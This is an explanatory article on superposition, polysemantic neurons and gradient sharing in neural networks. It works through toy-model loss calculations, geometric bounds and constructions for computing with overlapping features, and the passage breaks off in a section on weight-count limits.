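# Superposition and gradient sharing: how many features come to use the same neural network weights

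## What does it mean for features to share weights?

In superposition, a layer of a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. Gradient sharing occurs during learning, when the training signals from many different examples update the same weights. Both ideas come up in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs.

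### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a picture, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. This function is often the ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training, so what the network has learned is stored in the weights.

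The activations of a layer with *d* neurons are *d* numbers, which together specify a point in a *d*-dimensional space called activation space. Each neuron is one axis of that space.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents: a curve at a certain angle, a floppy ear, text in French. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay on the image-classification network InceptionV1, proposed that features correspond to directions in activation space. A direction can run along an axis, in which case a single neuron stands for the feature, or between axes, in which case the feature appears as a pattern across several neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote the idea as a sum. If features 1, 2 and so on have the values x₁, x₂, … and the directions W₁, W₂, …, the layer's activations are

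x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

One reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the activations and the feature's direction, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words, give a well-known example of features as directions. The vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". Describing features as directions is an approximation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites work on language models in which some quantities vary along curves and some concepts take up several dimensions.

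A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them that together carry out one computation. For example, one neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars by combining window features from the upper part of its field of view with wheel features from the lower part. Olah and colleagues argued that people can read such procedures from the weights. They tested this on curve detectors by setting all the weights by hand, following their own account of the circuit, and the handmade version behaved much like the original.

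### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons respond to several unrelated features. Neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether the three have something subtle in common, Olah and colleagues used feature visualization, which adjusts an image until it excites a neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing common to all three. Language models have such neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text.

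A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

Superposition is one explanation for these neurons, as the car detector illustrates. In the layer after it, Olah and colleagues found that the network spreads its car feature over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs, where they had expected another clean car neuron. They named this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, since a later layer can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear in the same picture. There is room for many features to overlap because, although a space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially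 with *n*. Elhage and colleagues later defined superposition as having more features than dimensions, the definition now in general use, and showed in small artificial networks that training can produce it.

Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. For example, a layer of two neurons can represent three features with directions of length one spaced 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two of these directions is −½. If only the second feature is active, with value 1, a readout of the first returns −½ when it should return 0. Such errors matter less when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because a feature interferes with others only when it is active.

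Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the simplest example. Suppose two neurons carry one feature each, with values f₁ and f₂, and the two feature directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. The first neuron now has the activation (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the second (f₁ + f₂)/√2, so each responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, and adding the two activations and dividing by √2 returns exactly f₁. The two features fit in two dimensions without overlapping, and the neurons respond to both only because the feature directions do not line up with them.

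The converse does hold. When there are more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features, as both *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) point out.

Chance and the task itself, like rotation, can produce polysemantic neurons without a shortage of dimensions. According to the workshop paper *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, features can end up on the same neuron by chance even when there are enough neurons for all of them. Shi and colleagues trace this to random starting weights that happen to favor one neuron for several features. For the task as a cause, the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a network that must multiply two numbers, x and y. A natural solution uses the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, so some neurons track x + y and respond when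 either number is large. Someone who varied one input at a time would call those neurons polysemantic, although the problem has exactly two dimensions.

Bricken and colleagues add a case in which the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is itself lower when a neuron responds to more than one feature. Their imaginary network has one neuron, which either fires or does not, and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. This polysemantic neuron cannot distinguish A from B, so the case is not superposition under the stricter definition that Shi and colleagues adopt, which requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover each feature's value to within a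 set error.

None of this makes superposition unlikely in real networks. According to the Alignment Forum post, superposition probably accounts for a substantial part of the polysemanticity that researchers see, and the post gives no concrete demonstration of the alternatives in a real model. But researchers have to count the features and measure the angles between them to identify superposition, because a list of mixed neurons can't distinguish it from the alternatives.

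### What a training step does

Training starts with mostly random weights and improves them in small steps. For each example, the loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's output was. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Together, the entries point in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so a training step moves the weights the opposite way.

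In practice a step uses a batch of examples. The training program computes a gradient for each, averages them, and subtracts a small multiple of the average from the weights:

new weights = old weights − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B)/B

Here g₁ to g_B are the per-example gradients, B is the batch size, and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Suppose the gradients of three examples have the entries +3, +1 and −1 for one weight. The average is +1, so the weight decreases, even though the third example alone would have raised it. Common optimizers such as Adam rescale the average based on earlier steps, but they also apply one pooled update to one set of weights.

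Gradient sharing means that several examples, tasks or positions in a text update the same weights. Gradients from different examples can point in similar directions, so that one step lowers the loss on all of those examples, or in opposing directions, so that the gradients partly cancel.

A training example does not necessarily change every weight. The gradient for a weight leading out of a neuron is the neuron's activation times an error signal from the receiving end, so an example that leaves the neuron inactive does not update its outgoing weights. Superposition therefore affects which features share gradients. In InceptionV1, for example, a picture of a car activates neurons that mostly detect dogs. If the network had still been in training with its features arranged this way, the picture would have changed weights that dog recognition also depends on.

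### Three reasons for shared weights

Features can share weights because a layer has too few dimensions to give each feature its own. The car feature among the dog neurons is an example, if Olah and colleagues are right that the network spread it out to save neurons. The weights leading out of those neurons are then used for both cars and dogs, although nothing about a car helps to recognize a dog. In a wider layer, the two could in principle have separate neurons.

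Two tasks may use the same weights because they need the same computation. The best examples come from transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and its MLP blocks, which are ordinary layers of neurons, process each token's activations separately.

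Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in the language model GPT-2 Medium. In the first, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and must complete "Robert gave a ring to" with "Matthew". In the second, it reads a list of three colored objects and must give the color of one. They measured each attention head's importance by replacing its activation with its value on a different input and checking how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 served both tasks. In each task, some heads detect that a word has occurred twice, and others copy a candidate answer to the output. The repetition steers the copying away from Robert in the first task and toward the right object in the second.

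Merullo and colleagues had two reasons to think that the color and name circuits didn't just happen to be in the same place. In the smaller GPT-2, a circuit that other researchers had found for comparing numbers had essentially nothing in common with the name circuit. And when Merullo's team adjusted four heads to make the color circuit work more like the name circuit, accuracy on colors rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.

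Some shared components are less clear cases. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that the circuits for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B have 17 components in common, 14 of which are whole MLP blocks. Each block contains thousands of neurons, and in the same study, circuits built from individual neurons were far more specific to their tasks. Six tasks can evidently use the same block but largely different weights inside it.

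A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text. During training it predicts the next token at every position, each prediction has its own loss, and the gradient for the text is the sum of the gradients of those losses. An error at the fiftieth token therefore also changes how the network processes the second token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this circuit sharing.

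One of their artificial tasks makes the effect easy to see. The first half of each sequence consists of random tokens, and the second half repeats whichever tokens were most frequent in the first. The most frequent token so far is the only information that matters for predicting the second half, but it doesn't help in the first half, where the next token is random. The weights that learn to compute this feature in the second half also operate on the first, so the feature can appear in both. Convolution works similarly in image networks such as InceptionV1, applying the same small grid of weights at every place in the picture.

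Of the three situations, only the shortage of dimensions is called superposition. Gradient sharing occurs in all three, so knowing that two examples update the same weights is not enough to tell why they do. The reason matters in practice because extra width should relieve the shortage, but no amount of it gives each position its own parameters. A training step that improves a computation for one task may well help another task that reuses it. But when two unrelated features share weights only for lack of room, a step that helps one may just as easily harm the other.

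Mircea and colleagues propose in *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition* that shared gradients and superposition are together a mechanism by which language models come to generalize, and that they explain how circuits emerge during training. Finding both in a network would not be enough to establish this, because gradient sharing takes place in every network that learns from batches, whether or not a given circuit forms. An explanation has to include when the gradients of different examples begin to agree and what the overlap between features contributes to that agreement.

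## Why would training overlap features instead of dropping some of them?

A layer with too few dimensions for all its features could avoid overlap by representing only the most useful ones, at right angles so that they don't interfere with each other. To find out when overlap gives a lower loss than dropping features, Elhage and colleagues trained a network so small that some of its losses can be calculated by hand.

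### The toy model

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so the toy model uses artificial data whose features are known. Each input x is a list of n numbers, each the value of one feature. A feature is 0 with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a uniformly random value between 0 and 1. In the basic version, the features are independent. Below, p stands for 1 − S, the probability that a feature is active.

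The network squeezes the n features into m hidden dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reproduce the input:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a grid of weights with m rows and n columns. Column i, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. Wᵀ is the same grid with rows and columns exchanged, so the network reads each feature back along the direction in which it stored it. The biases b are n constants that training adjusts along with W. For a single feature, the output is

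x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of Wᵢ. The first term carries the feature's own value, and the sum is the interference from all the others. The loss is the squared error, weighted by importance and averaged over inputs:

L = average of Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts. It represents how useful the feature would be in a real task. For example, a detector for floppy ears is very useful to a network that tells dog breeds apart, but much less useful to one that sorts vehicles.

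The model stores more features when they are sparser. Elhage and colleagues trained it on five features of decreasing importance with two hidden dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important in a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU stored only the m most important features, however sparse they were.

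### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, with two equally important features and one hidden dimension, shows where the difference comes from. In this case, W is a pair of numbers.

One option is W = (1, 0), which stores feature 1 exactly and drops feature 2. Nothing about x₂ reaches the output, so the network can only output a constant for it, and the constant with the smallest squared error is the mean. Feature 2 is active with probability p and averages ½ when active, which gives a mean of p/2. The bias can supply that. The expected error is then the variance of x₂, or the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. The square of a uniform random number between 0 and 1 averages ⅓, so the loss is

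p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4

The other option is W = (1, −1) with no bias, which stores the features in opposite directions along the same line. Now h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

- If neither feature is active, both outputs are 0, which is correct.
- If only feature 1 is active, the outputs are x₁ and ReLU(−x₁) = 0, which is also correct. The same goes for feature 2.
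- If both are active and x₁ is larger, the outputs are x₁ − x₂ and 0. Each falls short by x₂, so the squared errors add up to 2x₂², twice the square of the smaller value.

The smaller of two uniform random numbers exceeds t with probability (1 − t)², so its probability density is 2(1 − t). The average of its square is the integral of t² · 2(1 − t) from 0 to 1, which is ⅔ − ½ = ⅙. When both features are active, the error therefore averages 2 × ⅙ = ⅓. Both are active with probability p², so the loss is p²/3.

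At p = 0.1, the average error is 0.0033 with overlap and 0.031 with a dropped feature, about nine times as much. The two are equal when p/3 = ⅓ − p/4, or p = 4/7, and overlap is better below that value. Dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature is active, while overlap causes one only when both features are active, which is much rarer if the features are sparse.

This depends on the ReLU. Without it, an input with only feature 1 active produces an output of −x₁ for feature 2, where the correct answer is 0. The loss from overlapping the features rises to 2p/3, or 0.067 at p = 0.1, which is worse than dropping a feature. Shorter weights and suitable biases reduce it to p/3 − p²/4, the same as the loss from dropping one feature, but no lower, however sparse the features are. Shi and colleagues express the same limit in terms of variance. At every p, the best linear readout of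 h recovers half the variance of each feature, which adds up to the same total as recovering one feature in full.

The break-even point depends on how the feature values are distributed. Shi and colleagues use features that are either 0 or 1. When both are active, h is 0 and the network recovers neither, so overlap has an expected loss of 2p². Dropping one feature and outputting its mean has an expected loss of p − p², so the break-even point falls from 4/7 to ⅓.

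With more features, the same reasoning applies to each pair. In very sparse data, most of the inputs that contain anything contain a single active feature. For such inputs, with the active feature at value 1, Elhage and colleagues write the loss as

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second is the loss from interference. A negative dot product adds no loss here because the ReLU turns it into zero. A slightly negative bias does the same for small positive dot products, although it also lowers the output of active features, which the network offsets with longer vectors. In the linear model, every overlap adds to the loss, whatever its sign, and representing more than m features never lowers the total loss.

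### When a feature gets its own dimension

When features differ in importance, it may be better to give one of them the whole dimension. Let feature 1 have importance 1 and feature 2 have importance I. If the two features point in opposite directions, each has an expected squared error of p²/6, so the total loss is (1 + I)p²/6. Dropping feature 2 instead gives a loss of I(p/3 − p²/4). At p = 0.1, overlap gives a lower loss than dropping feature 2 when I is above about 0.06. By symmetry, it gives a lower loss than dropping feature 1 when I is below about 17.5. The range of I where overlap is best narrows to between ⅔ and 1½ at p = 0.5, and closes at p = 4/7.

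Elhage and colleagues mapped these regions by training ten models at each combination of sparsity and relative importance. As in the calculation, the models fell into three groups, with the second feature absent, sharing the dimension with the first, or using it alone. At a boundary between regions, the loss curves of two arrangements cross, so the best weights jump from one arrangement to the other. They call this jump a phase change, by analogy with water freezing.

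The best weights can also change gradually from one arrangement toward another instead of jumping. Tom McGrath of DeepMind showed this for part of the range in a comment published with the paper, where he solved the two-feature case exactly for a model without biases. He also found another arrangement, in which both weights are close to 1/√2 and have the same sign, so the hidden value mixes the two features. This arrangement occurs when both features are important and often active.

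More recent runs support the basic pattern with more features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports no superposition when the model had a dimension for every feature. With twice as many features as dimensions, 74% of the features were in superposition at a sparsity of 0.3. With four or eight times as many, the switch to superposition came at a higher sparsity, near 0.6.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

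A feature that shares its dimensions uses up only part of the space. Elhage and colleagues measure that part with a quantity they call the feature's dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length one, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a dimensionality of 1. In an opposite pair, each feature has 1/(1 + 1) = ½. In a triangle, where the dot products are −½, each has 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔.

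They trained a model with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions at many levels of sparsity to see which values occur in practice. The dimensionalities clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a regular shape.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dot products between features | Dimensionality of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | ½ |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −½ | ⅔ |
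| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −⅓ | ¾ |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | ⅖ |

They also found features that each took up ⅜ of a dimension, arranged in a twisted cube called a square antiprism. The 30-dimensional space held many such shapes at right angles to one another, so features interfered only with others in their own group. During training, the loss dropped suddenly when features jumped from one fraction to another.

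The pairs, triangles and tetrahedra have only negative dot products, which the ReLU removes when only one feature is active. The pentagon fits more features into two dimensions, but some of its dot products are positive, and the network needs negative biases to suppress them. All of these shapes fail on some inputs. For example, if all three features of a triangle are active with equal strength, their directions add up to zero. The hidden layer is then the same as when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

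The dimensionalities of all features add up to at most m. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) calls the same quantity capacity and treats it as a limited budget. At the best allocation, moving a little capacity from one feature to another cannot lower the loss, so a little more capacity must reduce the loss equally for every feature with a fractional share. A feature gets a full dimension if even the last bit of that dimension reduces the loss by more than this, and it gets nothing if even the first bit would reduce the loss by less.

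Features share dimensions only if each addition to a feature's capacity helps less than the last. If each addition helped more, the best allocation would give every feature a full dimension or none, and no features would overlap. Scherlis and colleagues found that in a network that computes a weighted sum of squared features, the gains diminish only if the features have a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a variable's spread comes from rare, large values, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution. A feature that is usually 0 but takes the values +1 or −1 with total probability p has a kurtosis of 1/p, which is above 3 when the feature is active less than a third of the time. At p = 0.1, features share dimensions if their importance is below the cutoff for a full dimension but above 2/9 of that cutoff.

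Features also overlap in this second model, but in a different arrangement. Scherlis and colleagues found one large block of overlapping features, whereas the features in Elhage's model form many small polygons and polyhedra. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this neat geometry was partly a product of their setup. Dimensionality can also be misleading in crowded layers. With 160 features in 20 dimensions at 99% sparsity, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* measured a dimensionality of about 0.08 for every feature, low enough to classify them all as dropped under the paper's own rule. But the vectors were longer than those of cleanly stored features and the reconstruction error was low, because the network was storing every feature, each overlapping with many others.

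Correlations between real features also affect which ones overlap. In the toy model, features that never occur together tended to end up in opposite directions, where sharing does no harm. Features that occur together tended to be at right angles or, when space was short, side by side. With even less space, the network stored only the sum of two such features and lost the difference between them. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) adds that overlap between correlated features can improve the reconstruction, because one feature's presence is evidence for the other. The features then form clusters and rings instead of regular polyhedra, especially when the hidden layer is very narrow or training penalizes large weights. Treating all overlap as noise therefore overstates its harm in data such as text, where features are correlated.

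### How much fits into m dimensions

Any set of more than m directions has to overlap somewhere, and one can calculate by how much. Take n directions of length one in m dimensions and list all their dot products in the n-by-n grid WᵀW. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues of the grid add up to n. At most m of them are nonzero, and m numbers with the sum n have squares that add up to at least n²/m. The squares of the eigenvalues have the same total as the squares of all the entries. Subtracting the n diagonal entries leaves

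Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² ≥ n(n − m)/m

There are n(n − 1) entries off the diagonal. The largest overlap must be at least the square root of their average square:

largest |Wᵢ · Wⱼ| ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

This is the Welch bound. For three directions in a plane it is ½, which is the overlap in the triangle. When n is much larger than m, it is close to 1/√m. In 100 dimensions, at least two of 10,000 directions must overlap by about 0.1 or more, and the bound for a million directions is hardly higher.

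Real arrangements can come close to this limit. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, construct m³ directions, or any other fixed power of m, in m dimensions with overlaps no larger than a constant times 1/√m. They use these directions to prove that overlap lowers the loss in a variant of the toy model that replaces the ReLU with an odd power such as the cube. With the cube and overlapping directions, the network can reduce the loss by an amount of order pm³, compared with at most order pm without overlap or with a linear output. The proof of this strongest result covers only extremely sparse data, with p below about 1/m³, so that on average no more than one of the m³ stored features is active at a time.

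Interference adds up when several features are active, and this limits a layer far more than the supply of nearly perpendicular directions. Suppose k features are active with value 1 in a layer with m dimensions, and each overlaps with some other feature by about 1/√m, with random signs. Together they shift that feature's readout by about √(k/m). In 1,000 dimensions, that is 0.1 for 10 active features and 0.3 for 100.

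Elhage and colleagues estimate the limit from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Recovering n features of which k are active takes about k log(n/k) dimensions. Since k is about pn, the number of features that fit grows in proportion to the width, at a rate that depends on sparsity. Ignoring a constant factor, the formula gives about 4 features per dimension at p = 0.1 and 22 at p = 0.01. The limit also depends on how the features are read out. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that the width must grow almost as fast as k² if a single linear map has to read every combination of k active features accurately.

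These limits mean that a network may overlap some features and drop others even when all are equally useful. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the toy model on 10,000 identical features, about 50 of them active in each input. In narrow layers, the features split into two groups, one with vectors of substantial length and one with vectors that shrank almost to zero. The network always stored more features than the layer had dimensions, and the number stored grew with the layer's width until it reached all 10,000.

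Their explanation compares how much a single feature adds to the loss if the network leaves it out and if the network stores it. Leaving it out adds the same amount at any width m. Storing it adds loss through interference, which rises with the number E of active features and falls as 1/m. The two amounts are similar when m is around E log(n/E), the same expression as in compressed sensing. For E = 50 and n = 10,000 this is about 265 dimensions, again up to a constant factor. Above this critical width the loss falls roughly as 1/m, which matches a 2025 prediction by Liu and others about model width. If some features are more frequent than others, the network leaves out the rarest ones first and needs a wider layer to store them all.

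### Storing examples instead of features

All these results come from training on unlimited data, with fresh random inputs at every step. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained the same model on a fixed number of examples, T. The model had two hidden dimensions and 10,000 features, each active with probability 0.001. They rescaled every example to length one.

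With few training examples, the feature directions had no visible pattern. The hidden activations of the examples, however, formed a regular polygon with T corners, so the network had stored the examples the way it otherwise stores features.

A network can store whole training examples in superposition for the same reason it can store sparse features that way. Each example contains about 10 active features out of 10,000, so two examples share only 0.01 active features on average, and their vectors are nearly always at right angles. The examples are also perfectly sparse, because only one is present at a time. When T is much smaller than n, storing T examples is easier than storing n features. But the stored examples are useless for new inputs, which combine the features differently.

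With thousands of examples, the network switched to storing features. It stored five of them as a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. At dataset sizes in between, neither the features nor the examples formed a clean shape, and the loss on new data rose before it fell again. This is double descent, in which more data or a larger model first makes performance on new data worse and then better. Henighan and colleagues also found it in models with more hidden dimensions, so it does not depend on having only two.

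Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who repeated the experiment, tested what determines the dataset size at which features take over. Changing the strength of the penalty on large weights had no effect. Changing the sparsity did, and in each case the switch came once the data contained each feature about ten times. This pattern was less clear in models with more hidden dimensions, but it fits the idea that a network must be trained on a feature in several different combinations before it can separate that feature from the others around it. The switch came at 20,000 examples in Jermyn's experiment and about 5,000 in the original, and neither Jermyn nor the original researchers could explain the difference.

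A layer can contain directions for both general features and frequently repeated training examples. When one example appeared five times in a dataset of 30,000, Jermyn's network stored it in place of one of the five features. A researcher who looks only for properties shared by many inputs would miss the directions for repeated examples. It is still unknown whether large models memorize in this way.

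### Polysemantic neurons by accident

The chance pairings of features described in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* arise even without the shortage of dimensions built into the toy model. *Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report on the same work, describes how they form during training.

They changed the toy model in three ways. The number of neurons m is at least as large as the number of features n, each input contains exactly one feature, and the loss includes a penalty λ on the total size of the activations. Without such a penalty, one could rotate the hidden space freely without affecting the loss, and the individual neurons would have no special role. Apart from constant factors, training then changes the direction of each feature at the rate

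(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) Wᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ) Wⱼ − λ sign(Wᵢ)

The first term stretches Wᵢ toward length one, and the second pushes apart directions that have a positive dot product. The third comes from the penalty and shrinks every nonzero weight at the same constant rate.

The first term makes each weight grow in proportion to its current size, while the third shrinks all weights at the same rate. Weights larger than λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink. As the vector's length approaches one, this threshold rises and more weights fall below it and shrink to zero, until each feature has a single neuron left. This is usually the neuron that happened to start with the largest weight for that feature.

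Two features have the same winning neuron with probability 1/m. If their weights on that neuron have the same sign, their dot product is positive, and the second term makes the neuron stop responding to at least one of them. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU in the output removes the interference, so nothing separates the features and the neuron ends up responding to both. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, half of them with opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about n²/(4m).

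The experimental results matched this estimate. For 256 features, the estimate gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 in a layer of 4,096, even though the larger layer has sixteen neurons for every feature. These accidental overlaps become rare only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features.

The mechanism depends on data in which features never occur together. In the two-feature example, storing a pair of independent features in opposite directions produces a loss of p²/3, while separate neurons would produce none. Training therefore favors separating them, but only weakly if they are rare, since the loss is about 0.0000003 at p = 0.001. A commenter on the report predicted that polysemantic neurons would largely disappear if features occurred together often enough. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most unrelated features rarely occur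 together, and agreed that the effect of co-occurrence needed testing. The penalty on activations is also uncommon in practice, although the later workshop paper identifies noise in the neurons as another possible cause of polysemantic neurons.

Two features may share a neuron by accident or because there are too few neurons. If they share it with opposite signs, they point in exactly opposite directions in both cases, so measuring angles does not reveal the cause. But if the cause is a shortage, giving each feature its own direction at the same width means dropping other features, which raises the loss. If the cause is an accident, an arrangement with separate neurons exists at the same width and has a loss at least as low. Adding neurons should end a shortage once there is one for every feature, while accidental sharing would persist far beyond that point. Accidental pairings should also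 change with the random starting weights, whereas pairings due to a shortage should recur to some extent, because correlations in the data influence which features share.

Lecomte and colleagues propose repairing a neuron that represents two features by accident. They would copy the neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise and continue training, hoping that each copy takes over one feature. But the copy also adds a dimension to the layer, so a split could equally succeed because the layer had too few dimensions.

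Applying any of these tests to a real network requires estimating how many dimensions it uses, and the number of neurons can be a poor guide. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports on image-classifying transformers whose activations had 384 dimensions, far more than they would seem to need to sort pictures into ten classes. Stronger weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all weights a little at each step, confined the activations to fewer effective dimensions and increased interference between features. A layer that looks wide enough for every feature may therefore still use too few dimensions to keep them from interfering.

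## Can a network compute with overlapping features, or only store them?

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues stores features and reproduces them, with one output ReLU per feature to remove interference. A larger network uses overlapping features as inputs to further computation, and a layer with fewer neurons than features can't give each feature its own ReLU. Two circuits can share weights only if both still compute the right results despite interference from each other's features.

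Computation in superposition means computing new features from overlapping ones with fewer neurons than new features. The new features have to be nonlinear functions of the old ones, because the next layer can form any weighted sum directly. The standard example is AND, which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. A single neuron computes it as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Recognizing a full name takes an AND of a first name and a last name. The post *Computation in Superposition* describes a handmade network that recognizes eight famous athletes with six neurons. Each neuron is assigned a group of four athletes. It has a weight of 1 from each of their first and last names and a bias of −1, so it is active only if both the first and last name belong to its group. Each athlete belongs to three groups, and no two athletes belong to the same three. "Peyton Manning" activates three neurons, while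 the invented "Peyton Ruth" activates only the two whose groups include both Peyton Manning and Babe Ruth. The network outputs "famous" when three neurons are active. Doubling the number of athletes takes only two more neurons, so 64 athletes need 12.

### Computing every AND at once

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a harder problem called universal AND. The input has n features, each 0 or 1, with at most k active, and the task is to compute the AND of every pair. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs. A network could use one neuron for each pair, but when few features are active at once, it can use far fewer.

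In their construction, each of the m neurons has a weight of 1 from a random subset of the features and a weight of 0 from the rest. Any given feature is in a neuron's subset with probability q. With a bias of −1, the neuron's activation is

ReLU(number of active features in its subset − 1)

which is zero unless at least two features in the subset are active. To read out the AND of features 1 and 2, one averages the activations of all neurons whose subsets contain both. There are about q²m such neurons.

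If features 1 and 2 are active and nothing else is, all of these neurons have an activation of 1, and so does their average. Other active features add errors, but each of them is in the subsets of only a fraction q of the neurons. With k active features in total, the expected readout is

- 1 + (k − 2)q if both features of the pair are active,
- (k − 1)q if one of them is active, and
- about k(k − 1)q²/2 if neither is.

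For k = 4 and q = 0.05, these values are 1.10, 0.15 and 0.015, so a threshold of ½ separates the first case from the other two. The actual readout for a pair depends on which subsets contain the other active features, but averaging over many neurons keeps it close to the expected value. Giving each pair 100 neurons requires a layer of 100/0.05² = 40,000 neurons, less than a tenth of the number of pairs among 1,000 features. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of features, so with 10,000 features, the same 40,000 neurons give usable readouts for nearly all of the 50 million pairs.

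With more pairs, at least one is more likely to have a large error, so guaranteeing a small error for every pair requires the layer to grow with n, though slowly. Hänni and colleagues prove that about (log n)⁸/ε² neurons are enough to keep every error below ε. For large enough n, this grows far more slowly than n². But (ln 1,000)⁸ is about 5 million, ten times the number of pairs among 1,000 features, so at that size the guarantee is no better than using a separate neuron for each pair.

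The proof also assumes that every input feature has its own neuron in the previous layer. If the inputs overlap, each neuron has to read the features in its subset from their directions, with an error of about √(k/m) per feature. A subset contains about qn features, so if the errors have random signs, they add up to about √(qnk/m). Since q is roughly 1/√m in the construction, the total is about √(nk/m^1.5). For a fixed k, this stays small only if m grows at least as fast as n^⅔. Hänni and colleagues give n^⅔ as their main result, and one of their theorems gives √n for a single layer with well-chosen input directions.

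Hänni and colleagues also prove that a layer can compute universal AND without any training, if it is wide enough and has random, normally distributed weights and no bias. To read out the AND of two features, the readout adds the activations of neurons whose weights from those features have the same sign and subtracts the activations of neurons whose weights have opposite signs. When both features are active, weights of the same sign produce larger totals, positive or negative, than weights of opposite signs. The ReLU sets the negative totals to zero, so the same-sign neurons have higher activations on average, and the difference between the two groups gives the AND.

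Researchers can study a network by training linear readouts, called linear probes, on its activations. A probe can find the AND of two features even if no later layer uses it, so a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds.

### A limit set by the number of weights

Universal AND always computes the same set of ANDs, and its neuron count excludes the readout weights. But a circuit needs particular ANDs and has to pass them to the next layer in compressed form. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a limit for this case by counting how much information the weights must contain.

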